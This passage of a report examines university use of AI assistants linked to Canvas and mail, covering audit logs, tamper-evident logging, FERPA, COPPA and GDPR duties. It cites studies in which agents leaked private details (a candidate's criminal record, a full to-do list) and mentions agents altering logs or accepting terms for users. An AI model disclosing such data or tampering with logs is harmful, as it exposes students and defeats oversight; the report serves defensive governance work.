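A *correlation identifier*, such as the `trace_id` in the sample entry, is a reference number that several systems store with their own records of the same task. The July revision of MCP documents standard names for the fields that carry it, so that tools from different developers can follow the same call (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The identifier matters more now that the protocol has no sessions, because a server can no longer group a lecturer's calls by session number.

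Canvas may not receive or store the identifier, so the MCP server should save any request number that Canvas returns alongside the identifier. Because the client chooses the identifier, a faulty or hostile client could reuse an old one. The identifier therefore helps an investigator find the right records but doesn't prove who created them.

Microsoft puts two identifiers in its access tokens, one for the whole sign-in session and one for the individual token. Both appear in its sign-in, Exchange, Graph, SharePoint and Teams logs. If someone steals a lecturer's token, an administrator can search those logs for what the thief did with it. Microsoft notes that the identifiers are missing from some Exchange entries that combine several events, and from entries that background processes create. Two tasks that use the same token also share the same identifiers, so the connector still needs to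 give each task its own number.

### What Microsoft records

When a lecturer uses Microsoft 365 Copilot, the audit record shows the user, the time, the application and any agent involved. Microsoft says the record also lists the files and emails Copilot used, their sensitivity labels, and whether Copilot read, created or modified each one. It also shows whether Microsoft's software detected a prompt injection in the material. The record identifies the prompt and response by number but doesn't contain their text. The common fields Microsoft lists don't include one for who approved an action.

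Microsoft charges extra for similar records of other companies' assistants. The price depends on the number of records, and an administrator has to switch on pay-as-you-go billing. A university whose staff use Claude or ChatGPT might therefore have less complete records of those assistants than of Copilot.

Microsoft is also testing a set of MCP servers that give agents access to mail, calendars and Teams. Its *Work IQ MCP overview (preview)* says administrators can inspect the tools an agent called, the parameters it passed and the outcomes. An investigator would learn more from these records than from a list of opened files, but the records can also contain the text of messages, because that text can be among a mail tool's parameters.

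Researchers and Microsoft itself have documented several gaps:

- **Missing file names.** Copilot could use a SharePoint file without the audit record naming it, as Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) explains. A test after the fix produced a complete record. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1218* dates the fix to 17 August 2025 and says Microsoft reportedly chose not to notify customers.
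- **Unrecorded changes to agents.** Datadog's *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) found that Microsoft's tool for building agents failed to log four kinds of change in September 2025. They included removing an agent's sign-in requirement and switching off its conversation log. Microsoft fixed all four by October, but Datadog then found that it logged two of them only some of the time. In March 2026, Microsoft said it couldn't reproduce the problem.
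- **A limit on mail records.** According to Microsoft's *Use MailItemsAccessed to investigate compromised accounts*, Exchange stops recording which messages someone opened once a mailbox generates more than 1,000 such records in under 24 hours. Petri's *Interpreting the Office 365 MailItemsAccessed Audit Event* says the pause lasts 24 hours and quotes Microsoft's figure of under 1% of mailboxes affected. That figure predates widespread use of agents, which can search a mailbox far more often than a person would.
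- **An incomplete dashboard.** Microsoft records the activity of Copilot Cowork, its agent for longer tasks, in the audit log, but that activity doesn't appear on the page for monitoring AI.

The missing file names are the most serious of these problems when a student complains. If a record from before the fix doesn't list a welfare file, the university still can't rule out that Copilot accessed it.

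### What Google records

Google's logs distinguish actions by its own assistant, Gemini, from actions by the user. Since 2024, Google Drive has logged an event for each file that Gemini reads to answer a question (Google, 2024). Google's *Updates to Gmail log events* (2025) announced a similar event for email, which records Gemini as the application that opened the message. Google's *Access Gemini Audit logs using the Reporting API* (2025) describes another log, which records the action, the app and the Gemini feature involved. In September 2026, Google extended logging to Gemini Notebook (*Introducing comprehensive audit logs for Gemini Notebook in the Workspace Admin console*, 2026).

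Google's *OAuth log events* describes a log that covers other companies' assistants. The log records which people use which outside apps, and each time someone authorises an app to access Google data. A university could use this to find every lecturer who has connected a particular assistant, but the university couldn't tell from a connection made in October which students' emails the assistant read in November.

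Some activity is recorded only if an administrator turns on logging. IT Brief UK reports that Gemini Enterprise, Google's assistant for searching an organisation's data, doesn't record what users read and write during chats unless someone turns on a separate log. Recording prompts and responses requires another setting. The university has to make these choices before an incident, because a log doesn't capture activity from before it was turned on.

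### Noticing a problem in time

The identity security company Delinea surveyed 2,254 IT and security leaders at organisations with at least 500 employees in eight countries. Campus Technology's *Survey Reveals Data Governance Enforcement Gap for Agentic AI Tools* (2026) reports that 99.7% had a formal policy on what data AI tools may access. About 51% said their organisation checked access against the policy in real time, and 19% said it could detect in real time when an agent exceeded its intended scope.

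Delinea sells products for controlling this kind of access, and the figures are self-reported and not specific to universities. In the same survey, 87% of respondents said their organisation had experienced or suspected an incident in the past year in which an AI tool accessed sensitive data it didn't need. "Suspected" could cover many situations, and some respondents may suspect incidents because they can't check.

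The NSA recommends feeding MCP logs into an organisation's existing security monitoring. The reminder task is predictable, so the university could set simple alerts for more than 30 student lookups in one task, a message sent without an approval, or any request after the task has closed. An alert won't retrieve data that has already left, but it could get an agent stopped on the first night instead of at the end of term.

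### Making changes to the log visible

An attacker who controls an agent, or an employee who made a mistake, may want to alter the log. A *tamper-evident* log makes such changes detectable, usually by including the hash of each entry in the next one:

```text
hash of entry 2 = H(contents of entry 2 + hash of entry 1)
hash of entry 3 = H(contents of entry 3 + hash of entry 2)
```

`H` is the function that calculates the hash. If someone changes entry 2, its hash changes and no longer matches the one stored in entry 3. A person with full control of the log could recalculate every later hash, so the university should regularly copy the latest hash to a system that the agent and its administrators can't change. This method protects only what the server recorded. It would not have revealed the file names missing from Copilot's records, because they were never recorded.

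### What to keep, and who may read it

A complete log is itself a collection of personal data. If it includes every prompt and result, it contains the names of students who missed the deadline and perhaps the reasons they gave. It also shows when each lecturer worked and what they asked. Surapani and colleagues warn that such a log is a high-value target and recommend encrypting sensitive fields and limiting the purposes for which people may read it.

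Hashes reduce the amount of text in the log, but they don't always hide the text they replace. Anyone can hash the numbers from 0 to 100 and compare the results with the hash of a mark. The server can prevent this by combining the mark with a random value before hashing it, and storing that value with the personal details outside the log. The university can then delete the details and the random value without breaking the chain of entries.

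The vendors' default retention periods don't match a university's needs. Microsoft keeps Copilot audit records for 180 days by default, depending on the licence and settings, while OpenAI keeps its compliance log files for 30 days. If a mark is entered on 30 November, a record kept for 180 days is deleted at the end of May, possibly before the student sees a final grade and appeals. Keeping every prompt for years would prevent this but create a larger problem.

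A university could set different periods for different records. The periods here are suggestions, and the appeal deadline would vary:

| Record | What to keep | How long | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads and searches | The sample entry's fields, with student codes and no text | 90 days | Security staff |
| Messages sent | The same fields, plus the hash of the text | One term | Security staff; the lecturer, for their own tasks |
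| Grade changes | The old and new marks, the approval and the lecturer's prompt | Until the appeal deadline passes | Staff handling an appeal |
| Full prompts and results | Only for tasks that triggered an alert | 30 days, or until the investigation ends | Named investigators |

The people who run the agent shouldn't be able to delete its log, and the system should record each time someone opens the log. A head of department could use the log to check how quickly lecturers mark unless a rule forbids it. Students may ask to see entries about themselves, and these are easier to find if the server can search by student code.

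Lawyers may also ask for the records. Office 365 for IT Pros reports the law firm Redgrave's concern that if a log shows Copilot opened a file, even briefly during a search, the other side in a lawsuit may demand that file. Copilot's full responses are also kept outside the audit log, in compliance records in the user's mailbox. A university that decides to keep one copy for less time therefore needs to check the other.

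### A disputed grade change

Suppose the lecturer asks the assistant to enter a mark for a late essay. The mark in Canvas is 58, but the lecturer's written feedback gives 68. If the assistant used the lecturer's personal token and the MCP server kept no log, Canvas may show only that the lecturer's account entered the mark. If the lecturer blames the assistant, neither the lecturer nor the student can prove that the assistant made the error.

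With the log described here, the university can show that the assistant made the change, that Canvas accepted 58 where there had been no mark, and that someone signed in as the lecturer approved a page showing 58. With a copy of the latest hash stored outside the server, it could also show that nobody had edited the entry since.

The source of the error is harder to prove. If the university kept the prompt and it reads "enter 68", the model or the connector introduced the mistake. If it reads "enter 58", the lecturer probably mistyped. If the lecturer instead told the assistant to take the mark from a document, investigators would need that document as it was then. Finding injected text in it wouldn't prove that the text caused the model to output 58.

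The approval is also limited as evidence. Surapani and colleagues distinguish between proving that someone used a particular key and proving that a person understood and intended the result. Cryptography can prove only the first. The lecturer may have clicked "approve" without reading the page, or a colleague may have used the lecturer's unlocked laptop. Having the lecturer retype the mark on a confirmation page would provide stronger evidence than a click, and would probably have caught the mistake before the student saw it.

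## Consent and notice for students and others in the data

A complete log can record the lecturer's approval of the connector and of every message it sent, but it contains no consent from the 180 students because nobody asked them. With OAuth, either the account holder approves access or one administrator consents for everyone in the organisation, although most of the data covered by either approval is about other people.

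This gap is easy to miss because "consent" has two meanings. On an approval page, it means an account holder lets software use their access. In privacy law, it means the person the data describes agrees to a particular use of it. The lecturer can give the first kind of consent but not the second for a student.

### Written consent under FERPA

FERPA applies to institutions that receive funding from the US Department of Education. At a university, FERPA rights belong to the student, whatever their age. The regulations in the U.S. Department of Education's *FERPA* generally require the university to get a student's signed and dated written consent before it discloses identifiable information from their education records. The consent must specify the records, the purpose and the party who will receive them. An electronic signature is enough.

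An OAuth approval page meets few of the requirements for consent. It names the assistant and lists kinds of data, but it gives no purpose, and the user approves it instead of the students whose records are shared. The regulations also count permitting access to records as disclosure. A lecturer who gives an outside company a Canvas token may therefore have disclosed every record the token opens, even if the company's software reads only one class list.

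Collecting 180 signed consent forms to send an essay reminder would be impractical, so universities rely on exceptions. The main one lets a university share records without consent with *school officials* who have a *legitimate educational interest*, usually meaning they need the record to do their job. Lecturers qualify for their own courses. *Family Educational Rights and Privacy* (2008), an amendment published in the Federal Register, extended the exception to outside contractors.

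A company that provides an AI tool must meet three conditions to count as a school official, and the university has a further duty to limit access.

| Requirement | Assistant the university has vetted | Tool a lecturer installs alone |
|---|---|---|
| The company does work the university has outsourced and would otherwise give to employees | Probably met, since staff would otherwise check for missing essays | Doubtful, since the university has outsourced nothing to the company |
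| The university directly controls how the company uses and keeps the records | A contract can set retention, deletion and audits | The lecturer has accepted the company's standard terms, and the university may not know of them |
| The company uses the records only for the original purpose and doesn't pass them on | The contract can forbid training and resale | Depends on the terms and on the lecturer's own settings |
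| The university uses reasonable methods to limit officials to records they have an interest in | An administrator can restrict scopes and tools | A personal token usually opens all the lecturer's courses |

The regulations don't automatically disqualify a tool because a lecturer chose it. But a lecturer who receives records as a school official generally can't pass them to another party without the student's consent, and a university that doesn't know about the tool will struggle to show that it has control over it. Guidance from the U.S. Department of Education (2016) contrasts traditional contracts, whose terms both sides agree on, with the terms of service that many online providers use instead.

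A supplier's assurances don't settle whether a service complies with FERPA. Training slides from the U.S. Department of Education quote "Our software is FERPA Compliant. We're School Officials" as its privacy advisers' favourite line from vendors, and say that no official FERPA seal of approval exists. The department's earlier *Student Privacy and Online Educational Services* (2014) says that schools will typically need to assess online services case by case.

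Some universities have set clearer rules. USNH's *Canvas*, a policy page for New Hampshire's public universities, lists Copilot and a tool called DeepThought as the only AI tools licensed and approved for FERPA data, and only when staff sign in through the university rather than with a personal account. Texas A&M University's *Canvas API Access Token Request Policy* (2025) requires anyone requesting a token to attest that they won't connect Canvas to outside vendors. A lecturer there who did so anyway would have difficulty claiming that the university had outsourced the work.

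Even after vetting an assistant and signing the right contract, a university may give it access to more records than a task needs, for example by letting it open every essay and grade in order to send a reminder. In written testimony to a US House committee, Venzke described FERPA's exceptions as narrow and said they don't permit blanket disclosures.

Clarke (2026) argues that the school-official exception is a structural weakness that puts students at risk as AI systems use more of their data. The regulations partly support this criticism. An organisation that receives records for certain research studies needs a written agreement stating the purpose, the scope and when it will destroy the data, but the school-official exception doesn't expressly require one. A university must normally record each disclosure in the student's file, except for disclosures to school officials. Its annual notice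 must give the criteria for who counts as an official, but doesn't have to list the companies. A student could therefore read the notice, inspect their file and still not learn that an AI provider had received their records.

FERPA also gives students little room to opt out within a course. A student can ask the university not to release *directory information*, such as a name or email address, to the public, but can't use that right to stop it from disclosing their name or university email address in a class they are taking. The fact that a student's essay is missing isn't directory information, so the university still needs an exception or written consent to share it.

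### Children under 13

The US Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) generally requires commercial online services to get a parent's verifiable consent before they collect the personal information of a child under 13. It rarely affects university courses, but it matters for connectors in schools and in university summer programmes for younger children.

The Federal Trade Commission's amended COPPA rule took effect in June 2025, and companies had until April 2026 to comply with most of it. A company now needs separate parental consent to disclose a child's data to a third party, unless the disclosure is integral to the service, and it can't keep the data indefinitely. The commission's guidance lets a school consent for parents if the company uses the data only for the school's educational purposes. The commission proposed adding this school consent provision to the rule but left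 it out of the final version, so schools still rely on the guidance. Student Privacy Compass' *2025 EdTech Guide* (2025) reminds suppliers that state laws and local contract requirements also apply.

### Why students' consent is doubtful under the GDPR

Under the GDPR, consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and a person must be able to withdraw it as easily as they gave it. According to the regulation's introductory text, consent is unlikely to be free where there is a clear imbalance of power, particularly if the organisation asking is a public authority. Many universities are public authorities, and students may not feel free to refuse when the lecturer who wants to use the assistant also marks their essays.

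In 2019, Sweden's data protection authority applied this reasoning to a school that had tested facial recognition to record the attendance of 22 students. The school had asked for the students' consent, but the authority decided the consent was invalid because the students depended on the school, and it fined the school board 200,000 kronor. Facial recognition is far more intrusive than an essay reminder, but the students' position was similar.

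A university could make a student's choice freer by having someone other than the lecturer collect the consent responses and keep them confidential from the lecturer, and by offering students who refuse the same service another way. Even then, consent is an awkward basis for a routine task, because any student can withdraw it halfway through term.

Universities can use other lawful bases instead. A public university will often rely on its *public task*, which includes teaching and assessment. A private one may rely on *legitimate interests*, which it must weigh against the students' interests and rights. A public authority can't use legitimate interests for its official tasks. Both bases cover only what is *necessary* for the purpose, so the connector's permissions matter. Reminding students who are late with an essay requires checking who has submitted it, but not sending an AI provider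 180 sets of grades and comments.

If the assistant reads a message about a student's illness, the university needs a second justification, because the GDPR gives health data extra protection. Explicit consent is one option. In *Data protection and privacy risks*, a chapter of its report on agentic AI, the UK's data protection regulator (the ICO) expects explicit consent to be difficult for agents unless people have a genuine choice, such as a service that also works without the sensitive data. The ICO adds that an agent may infer sensitive information even when its purpose doesn't involve any. For example, an agent might infer that a student has a chronic illness from three extension requests and a gap in attendance.

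### Notice and the right to object

A university that doesn't ask students for consent still has to inform them. Students gave Canvas most of their data themselves, so the university should have told them then why it needed the data and who would receive it. If it later adds an AI provider, it should update that notice, and it must tell students about any new purpose before using their data for it.

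When the data comes from someone else, such as a student's email about a flatmate, the university must inform the flatmate within a reasonable period and within a month at most. If it uses the data to contact the person, it must inform them by the first message, and if it plans to disclose the data to another organisation, by the time it does so. Exceptions include cases where contacting people would take disproportionate effort, but the university must then protect them in other ways, such as by publishing the information it would have given them.

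The ICO calls it *invisible processing* when an organisation uses people's information without their knowledge. The harm is partly practical, since a student who has never heard of the connector can't ask for a copy of the data, correct a mistake or object.

The right to object applies when a university relies on its public task or on legitimate interests. The student gives reasons related to their own situation, and the university must stop processing the data unless it can show compelling grounds that override the student's interests. Suppose a student is hiding from a violent former partner and wants no more companies than necessary to hold their details. The university would find it hard to show compelling grounds for sending that student's record to an AI provider, because Canvas can send a basic reminder without AI.

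With the narrow connector described earlier, the university could honour this objection with almost no extra work, because the server can omit the student's code from the list sent to the model and still send the student the reminder. With a personal token and full mailbox access, the lecturer would have to exclude the student's record from every search by hand, and would probably forget.

### Consent, accountability or fit with the setting

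The law leaves room for disagreement about what universities owe students. One view is that a university should get students' consent before sharing their records, even where the law accepts something less, because the records describe the students and the students bear the harm if a company loses the data. On this view, a university that finds it hard to ask 180 people could treat that difficulty as a reason not to share their records.

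Students give this view some support. For *"We're being tracked at all times"* (2020), Jones, Asher and colleagues interviewed more than 100 undergraduates at eight US institutions about learning analytics, the statistical analysis of student data. The students knew little about what their institutions collected. Many could see benefits, but they drew distinctions about when and with whom institutions should share data, and they valued informed consent. The interviews predate today's AI assistants, so they don't show how students would feel about a lecturer's connector. After the Canvas breach, *What Canvas knows about you* (2026), an article in The Daily Nexus, a student newspaper at the University of California, Santa Barbara, argued that students' data had never been private. One article doesn't show how many students share that view.

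Asking for consent more often doesn't make the answers more meaningful. A student with five courses might receive a dozen requests a term from people who mark their work, each naming a company the student doesn't know. Most would presumably click "agree", as users do with permission prompts. In a mailbox, a connector could also be unable to respect one person's refusal without reading each message to find out who sent it and whom it mentions. Consent works better for uses that a course can do without, such as a lecturer putting students' essays into an AI tool for a research project, because a student can refuse without losing any teaching.

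Those who prefer notice and institutional accountability want the university to be responsible for vetting connectors. It can employ people to read contracts, question suppliers and test connectors, which an individual student can't do. The ICO similarly stresses that organisations stay responsible for what their agents do with personal information. Staff can also put pressure on suppliers. *Microsoft Agrees to New Student Privacy Protections for AI* (Sparks, 2026) reports that Microsoft is the latest technology company to accept a national teachers' union's rules for data contracts.

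But accountability can fail without students noticing. They rarely read privacy notices and can't switch to another learning platform. Portland State University had a contract with Instructure, but for months after the Canvas breach it couldn't tell its users what the stolen messages contained. An institution that can't answer such questions has little accountability in practice. Accountability is still the better default for routine teaching, as long as students can find out which tools the university uses and someone outside the department can stop a tool from being used.

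### Contextual integrity

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum proposed a different test, *contextual integrity*, in 2004. A flow of information is appropriate if it follows the norms of the setting in which someone shared the information. A student may tell a lecturer about a bereavement and be upset if the same words reach a classmate, although the information is equally secret in both cases. *CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) describes a flow by five features: the person the data is about, the sender, the recipient, the type of data, and the *transmission principle* (the conditions under which the sender shares the data).

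This test addresses how information is used after it is read, which a token can't express. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) points out that permission to read information doesn't justify every later use of it. For example, a postal address may belong in a delivery request but not in a question to product support.

Suppose a student's mother, who has no connection to the university, emails the lecturer to say that her son is in hospital and will miss the essay deadline. The table compares her email with an ordinary submission record.

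| | Submission record in Canvas | The mother's email |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the data is about | The student | The student and the mother |
| Who shares it | The student | The mother |
| Expected recipients | The lecturer and other teaching staff | The lecturer, and perhaps a welfare adviser |
| Type of data | Whether the essay is in | Health and family news |
| Conditions of sharing | For teaching and marking the course | In confidence, to explain an absence |
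| Using it for a reminder through an approved assistant | Probably fits, if the provider uses it for nothing else | A new deadline fits; the full text probably doesn't |

Consent would work badly for the mother's email about her son. She couldn't have agreed to the assistant reading it before she wrote, her son may not know that she wrote, and it would be unreasonable to ask him for permission while he is in hospital. FERPA gives the mother no rights over her own details because she isn't a student at the university, but if the university keeps the email, it may have to treat it as part of her son's education record. The GDPR gives both of them rights, but the university owes them notice under different rules because it received the mother's details from her and the son's from someone other than him.

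If the lecturer enters the new deadline in Canvas, the assistant never has to open the mother's email, and the reason for the extension stays in that email.

A serious weakness of contextual integrity is that someone has to decide what the norms are. Norms for human readers have developed over generations, but those for AI assistants are only a few years old, and a university could make almost any practice seem normal by doing it for long enough. Nissenbaum responds by judging a new flow of information by whether it serves the purposes and values of its setting. This test helps with a reminder, which plainly serves teaching, but helps less with a tool that searches students' messages for signs of distress, which might protect students but also stop them from writing honestly.

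Even people who accept the approach disagree about particular cases. In *AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a human annotator checked 157 items that the benchmark treated as private and agreed on 94.3% of them, but thought that a detailed academic history might be appropriate to share when someone was assessing a scholarship application. A university would need a way to settle such disagreements, preferably with students involved.

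FERPA already contains a rough version of this test. Its "legitimate educational interest" standard limits who may receive a record, and its ban on reuse limits the recipient to the original purpose. But the university defines that interest, so a broad definition can make almost any data flow legitimate.

### Whether agents follow these norms

Recent tests suggest that a university shouldn't rely on a capable model to recognise what belongs in a message. In each test, the agent had legitimate access and no attacker was involved, so any leak was the agent's own mistake.

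Guo and colleagues tested 12 combinations of model and agent software on 936 tasks that involved email, documents, calendars and other applications. In one task, an agent had to send a hiring manager an update on job candidates, and it included a note about a candidate's criminal record that the manager did not need to see. The agents had instructions for the task but not the privacy rules the researchers used to judge them.

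In *Capable but Careless*, Goel and Gurevych (2026) gave 15 agents 117 everyday requests. Each request had some items that the answer had to include and others that it had to leave out. When asked to tell a colleague what was left on a to-do list, Claude Opus 4.7 sent all 12 items, including some that mentioned a vet, a plumber and an outside business contact. Fu and colleagues simulated 125 workplace cases and tested nine older models, including GPT-5 and Grok-3.

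| Study | What counts as a failure | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | At least one private item reaches someone who shouldn't have it | 32.5% (Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code) | 94.4% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) |
| Goel and Gurevych | The output includes at least one prohibited item | 13.7% (Claude Opus 4.7) | 98.3% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| Fu and colleagues | The final message discloses at least one sensitive item | 15.8% (DeepSeek-R1) | 50.9% (Grok-3) |

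These rates don't predict how often a lecturer's assistant would leak data. Guo and colleagues kept only tasks that had already made another agent leak, and Goel and Gurevych searched for scenarios likely to cause failures. They tell readers to use their figures to compare agents, not to estimate risk in ordinary use. Fu and colleagues describe no such filter and found lower rates, although their tasks and models also differed.

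The comparisons are more useful than the rates. Agents that completed tasks well didn't reliably leak less. Gemini 3.1 Pro had both the highest completion rate and the highest leakage in Goel and Gurevych's test. A low leakage rate can also be misleading. DeepSeek-R1 leaked less in the workplace test partly because its messages contained only 53% of the information they needed.

The software running the model also affected how often it leaked. Claude Opus 5 leaked in 32.5% of Guo and colleagues' tasks when it ran in Claude Code and in 43.6% in another agent program, OpenClaw. When each task was run five times, the share with at least one leak rose to 46.0% in Claude Code and 58.0% in OpenClaw. A single test without a leak therefore doesn't show that an assistant can safely send a weekly reminder.

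In Guo and colleagues' study, agents broke FERPA more often than any other law tested, often by revealing records of a person's performance. They protected credit card and social security numbers much better. A model may not treat a mark or a missed deadline as confidential because it doesn't look like a secret. In the workplace test, agents were generally more careful with outsiders than with people in their own organisation. GPT-5 disclosed something sensitive in 36% of messages to superiors, compared with about 17% of messages to outsiders. A university assistant that is discreet with a student's mother might therefore still tell the head of department too much about the student.

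Goel and Gurevych instructed three models to name the recipient and state what that recipient should receive before writing anything. Among the tasks the models attempted, average leakage fell from 51.7% to 16.2%, and the share of outputs with all the required information rose from 63.2% to 86.3%. A university could easily add this instruction to its assistant. Because some leakage remained, there is also reason to keep unneeded data away from the model.

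### Measures a university could take

A *course-level notice* is the cheapest measure, and it tells students more than a general privacy policy does. For the narrow version of the reminder, it might read:

> In HIST-210, a university-approved AI assistant helps your lecturer remind students about missing essays. The company that runs it receives a code for each late student. It does not receive your name, grades or essay, and it may not train its models on this data. Your lecturer checks every reminder. You can keep your record out of the assistant by writing to the privacy office. The office will not tell your lecturer, and you will still get reminders.

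Every statement in the notice has to be true. If the lecturer has connected a personal token to an unvetted tool, the university can't promise what data the company receives. The university should therefore write the notice before switching on the connector, so that it can find and fix whatever prevents it from making a statement truthfully.

People outside the university won't see a course page. A line in staff email signatures, with a link to a fuller notice, could tell them that an assistant may read their messages, but they would see it only after receiving a reply. The university could add the same information to the contact pages where outsiders find staff addresses. Someone who already had the lecturer's address, like the student's mother, might see neither.

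An *opt-out* gives students some control without requiring 180 answers. It is fair only if students can use it without being disadvantaged or identified to the person grading them. Under the notice above, the privacy office handles the request and the server applies it. An opt-out is much weaker in a mailbox, because a student can ask the university to exclude messages they send, but other people's messages may still discuss them.

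*Exclusions* protect people who never read the notice. A university could keep its assistant out of courses with very few students, disciplinary cases, and folders for references and welfare matters. The connector's own server has to enforce these limits because token scopes can't. Folder exclusions depend on staff filing messages correctly. The mother's email would arrive in the inbox, where the assistant could read it before the lecturer moved it.

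Leaving out particular fields is often more reliable. Dong and Liebowitz, in *Minimizing Data Exposure in Higher Education LLM Applications*, tested this with 150 invented student records and an AI adviser that answered two questions: whether a student was on track to graduate, and whether they should change their major. In one version, the adviser received all seven fields of the student's record. In the other, it fetched each field through a separate MCP tool. The researchers scored exposure by how sensitive each field was:

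```text
score = 3 × (name, email, student ID)
      + 2 × (average grade, credits earned)
      + 1 × (major, year)
```

Each part of the formula counts the fields that the model received. The full record scores 15 for each question, or 30 for the two. With separate tools, the average fell to about 10, mainly because the model never requested a name, email address or ID. But the quality of the answers also fell, from about 5.0 to 3.2 on a five-point scale. Quality fell most on the question about graduating, to about 2.1, and the researchers suggest that the model sometimes failed to fetch the grades and credits it needed. The same Claude model wrote and graded the answers, so the quality scores are less certain than the exposure scores.

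A university could probably get most of the privacy benefit without losing as much quality. If the server always withheld the three identifying fields and always supplied the other four, the score for the two questions would be 12, and the model would have all the academic information. The model can write the reminder without any field from a student's record.

| Measure | Whom it helps | Main weakness | Use for the reminder |
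|---|---|---|---|
| Course-level notice | Students who read it | Gives no control by itself | Yes, before the connector starts |
| Opt-out | Students who object | Hard to apply to mail about them | Yes, through the privacy office |
| Excluded courses and folders | Everyone in them | Depends on the server and on careful filing | Yes; exclude the whole mailbox |
| Excluded fields | Everyone in the data | Can remove something the task needs | Yes; give the model codes only |

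The university should first set exclusions on which data the assistant can access, because these protect students who never see the notice and correspondents who can't opt out. If a task needs the mailbox, such as checking whether anyone has emailed about an extension, the lecturer could select the relevant messages and give the assistant only those. This takes a few minutes, but it leaves the decision to the person the sender chose to write to.

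## How data-protection law applies to an agent's actions

If the lecturer's assistant sends the essay reminder with all 23 addresses visible to every recipient, the university is normally responsible under the EU's GDPR or the UK GDPR, the version the UK kept after leaving the EU and has since amended. The UK's regulator, the ICO, stressed in a January 2026 study of agentic AI that organisations remain responsible for the agents they develop, deploy or build into their systems. It added that agents aren't legal entities, even if an organisation tries to blame one for an error.

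Both regulations are binding, and so are court judgments on them. EU Court of Justice judgments bind courts across the EU, while UK courts may consider those made since 2021 but don't have to follow them. Regulators' guidance isn't binding, but it shows how they are likely to apply the law. In February, Spain's regulator, the AEPD, published unusually detailed guidance, *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026). The ICO's study is more tentative, and the ICO calls it "early thoughts". No European regulator appears to have published a decision about a university's AI connector, so the closest cases concern other software.

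### Controllers and processors

The *controller* decides why and how to use personal data, and a *processor* handles the data on the controller's behalf. The same company can be a processor for one use of the data and a controller for another.

| Party | Usual role in the reminder | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| University | Controller, because chasing missing essays is part of its teaching | Little, as long as staff are doing university work |
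| Canvas and the mail provider | Processors | Using the data for their own purposes, which makes them controllers for that use |
| Assistant provider | Processor, under a contract with the university | Using the data for its own purposes, such as training a model |
| Connector's developer | None, if the software runs on the university's computers and sends the developer nothing | Hosting the server, which normally makes the developer a processor |

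The AEPD suggests working out each company's role by asking what that role would be if a person did the same job without an agent. A company that receives personal data only to help with the university's task is a processor. If the assistant sent a student's enrolment details to a loan company, the loan company would be a separate controller because it would use them for its own purposes.

The GDPR requires a contract with every processor. The contract must limit the processor to the controller's instructions and cover security, deletion and the use of further processors. Those further processors can form a long chain. Instructure's own agent, for example, uses a Claude model through Amazon's hosting service, so a university that switches it on needs to know about every company in the chain.

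An agent can also add a company to the chain of those handling personal data without anyone noticing. The AEPD warns that an agent might accept terms or give consent on a user's behalf to get access to a service. A university can prevent this by denying the agent permission to sign up for services or add MCP servers. The university also has to keep a record of how it uses personal data, and the AEPD advises updating that record if an agent brings in new recipients, kinds of data or storage periods.

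### When a lecturer connects a personal account

If the lecturer uses a personal subscription, the university has no contract with the provider for that account. The provider may not accept the role of processor, since AI companies generally act as controllers for their consumer services. The exemption for purely personal or household activities doesn't apply, because reminding students is part of the lecturer's job.

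Lawyers could read the lecturer's position in two ways. On one reading, the university remains the controller because the lecturer is doing its work, and the university has broken the rules by using a processor without a contract. On the other, a lecturer who ignores a clear ban and chooses where to send the data becomes a controller too, and the university may then have to treat the connection as an unauthorised disclosure.

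In a more extreme case in 2020, the UK Supreme Court held that the supermarket chain Morrisons wasn't vicariously liable for an employee who had published colleagues' payroll data, because he was pursuing a personal grudge. A lecturer sending reminders is trying to do their job, so a university would find it harder to use that argument. Whichever reading is right, the university has its own duty to take reasonable security measures, which includes deciding who may create a Canvas token.

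The ICO also sees a problem for data protection officers, who monitor an organisation's compliance. Employees experimenting with agents may soon be using personal data in ways nobody planned, and an agent that exists for only a few minutes is easy to miss. An approval process for tokens lets the officer ask questions before any records leave Canvas.

### Purpose and data minimisation

*Purpose limitation* means that an organisation must collect personal data for specified, explicit purposes and not use it in ways incompatible with them. When setting a connector's permissions, the organisation applies this principle by deciding which tasks the connector is for.

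The ICO warns that organisations may set purposes too broadly, to cover anything an agent might do. For example, "supporting teaching" could cover sending essay reminders, ranking students by ability and searching their emails for signs of distress. "Reminding students about overdue coursework" is specific enough for a university to work out which tools the agent needs and refuse it others.

A token does not record the purpose it is meant for, so a lecturer who connected an assistant for reminders could later use it to look for students who always submit at the last minute. The university would first have to decide whether this new use was compatible with the original one. Under the GDPR, it would have to consider the link between the two purposes, the setting in which it collected the data, the data's sensitivity, the consequences for students and any safeguards.

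*Data minimisation* limits the data to what the purpose requires, and so governs the choice of scopes, tools and fields. In an example from the AEPD, an agent checking whether an employee is on an event's guest list could download the whole list or ask the organiser about that one person. The same choice arises when the assistant needs data on 23 late students and can retrieve 180 records from Canvas.

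Some people the ICO consulted wanted users to choose in advance what an agent may access for each purpose. Others argued that agents work better with more context. The ICO accepts that limited access can restrict what an agent does, but says organisations shouldn't grant access just because the information might be useful later. It describes managing this access as equivalent to the principle of least privilege.

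Access can probably breach the rule even if the agent never uses it, though this is less obvious. Suppose a lecturer's token can open 900 records but the assistant reads only 180. The university could argue that it hasn't processed the other 720 for this task, and a student could reply that the legal definition of processing includes making data available. The duty of *data protection by default* largely settles the question in the student's favour, because it expressly covers who and what can access the data as well as how much an organisation collects.

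### Design and security

Under the duty of *data protection by default*, the university's default settings must make only the necessary data available for each purpose. A connector is therefore hard to justify if it starts with every Canvas tool switched on and leaves lecturers to turn off the ones they don't need. The related duty of *data protection by design* applies both when the university chooses a system and when it runs one.

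These duties bind controllers, not software makers. If Canvas can't limit a scope to one course, the university, as controller, has to add its own limits, as the narrow reminder server does, or show that the remaining access is proportionate. The ICO says suppliers are responsible for providing systems that suit their customers' tasks, but that is a regulator's view and doesn't shift the university's legal duty onto the supplier.

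The security duty applies to both controllers and processors. It requires measures appropriate to the risk, taking account of current technology and cost. For a connector, this affects how long the university lets a token last, where it stores the token and which permissions it combines.

The AEPD recommends a minimum threshold, the *Rule of 2*. An agent shouldn't have all three of the following without human supervision:

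- input that might contain an attack;
- access to sensitive information;
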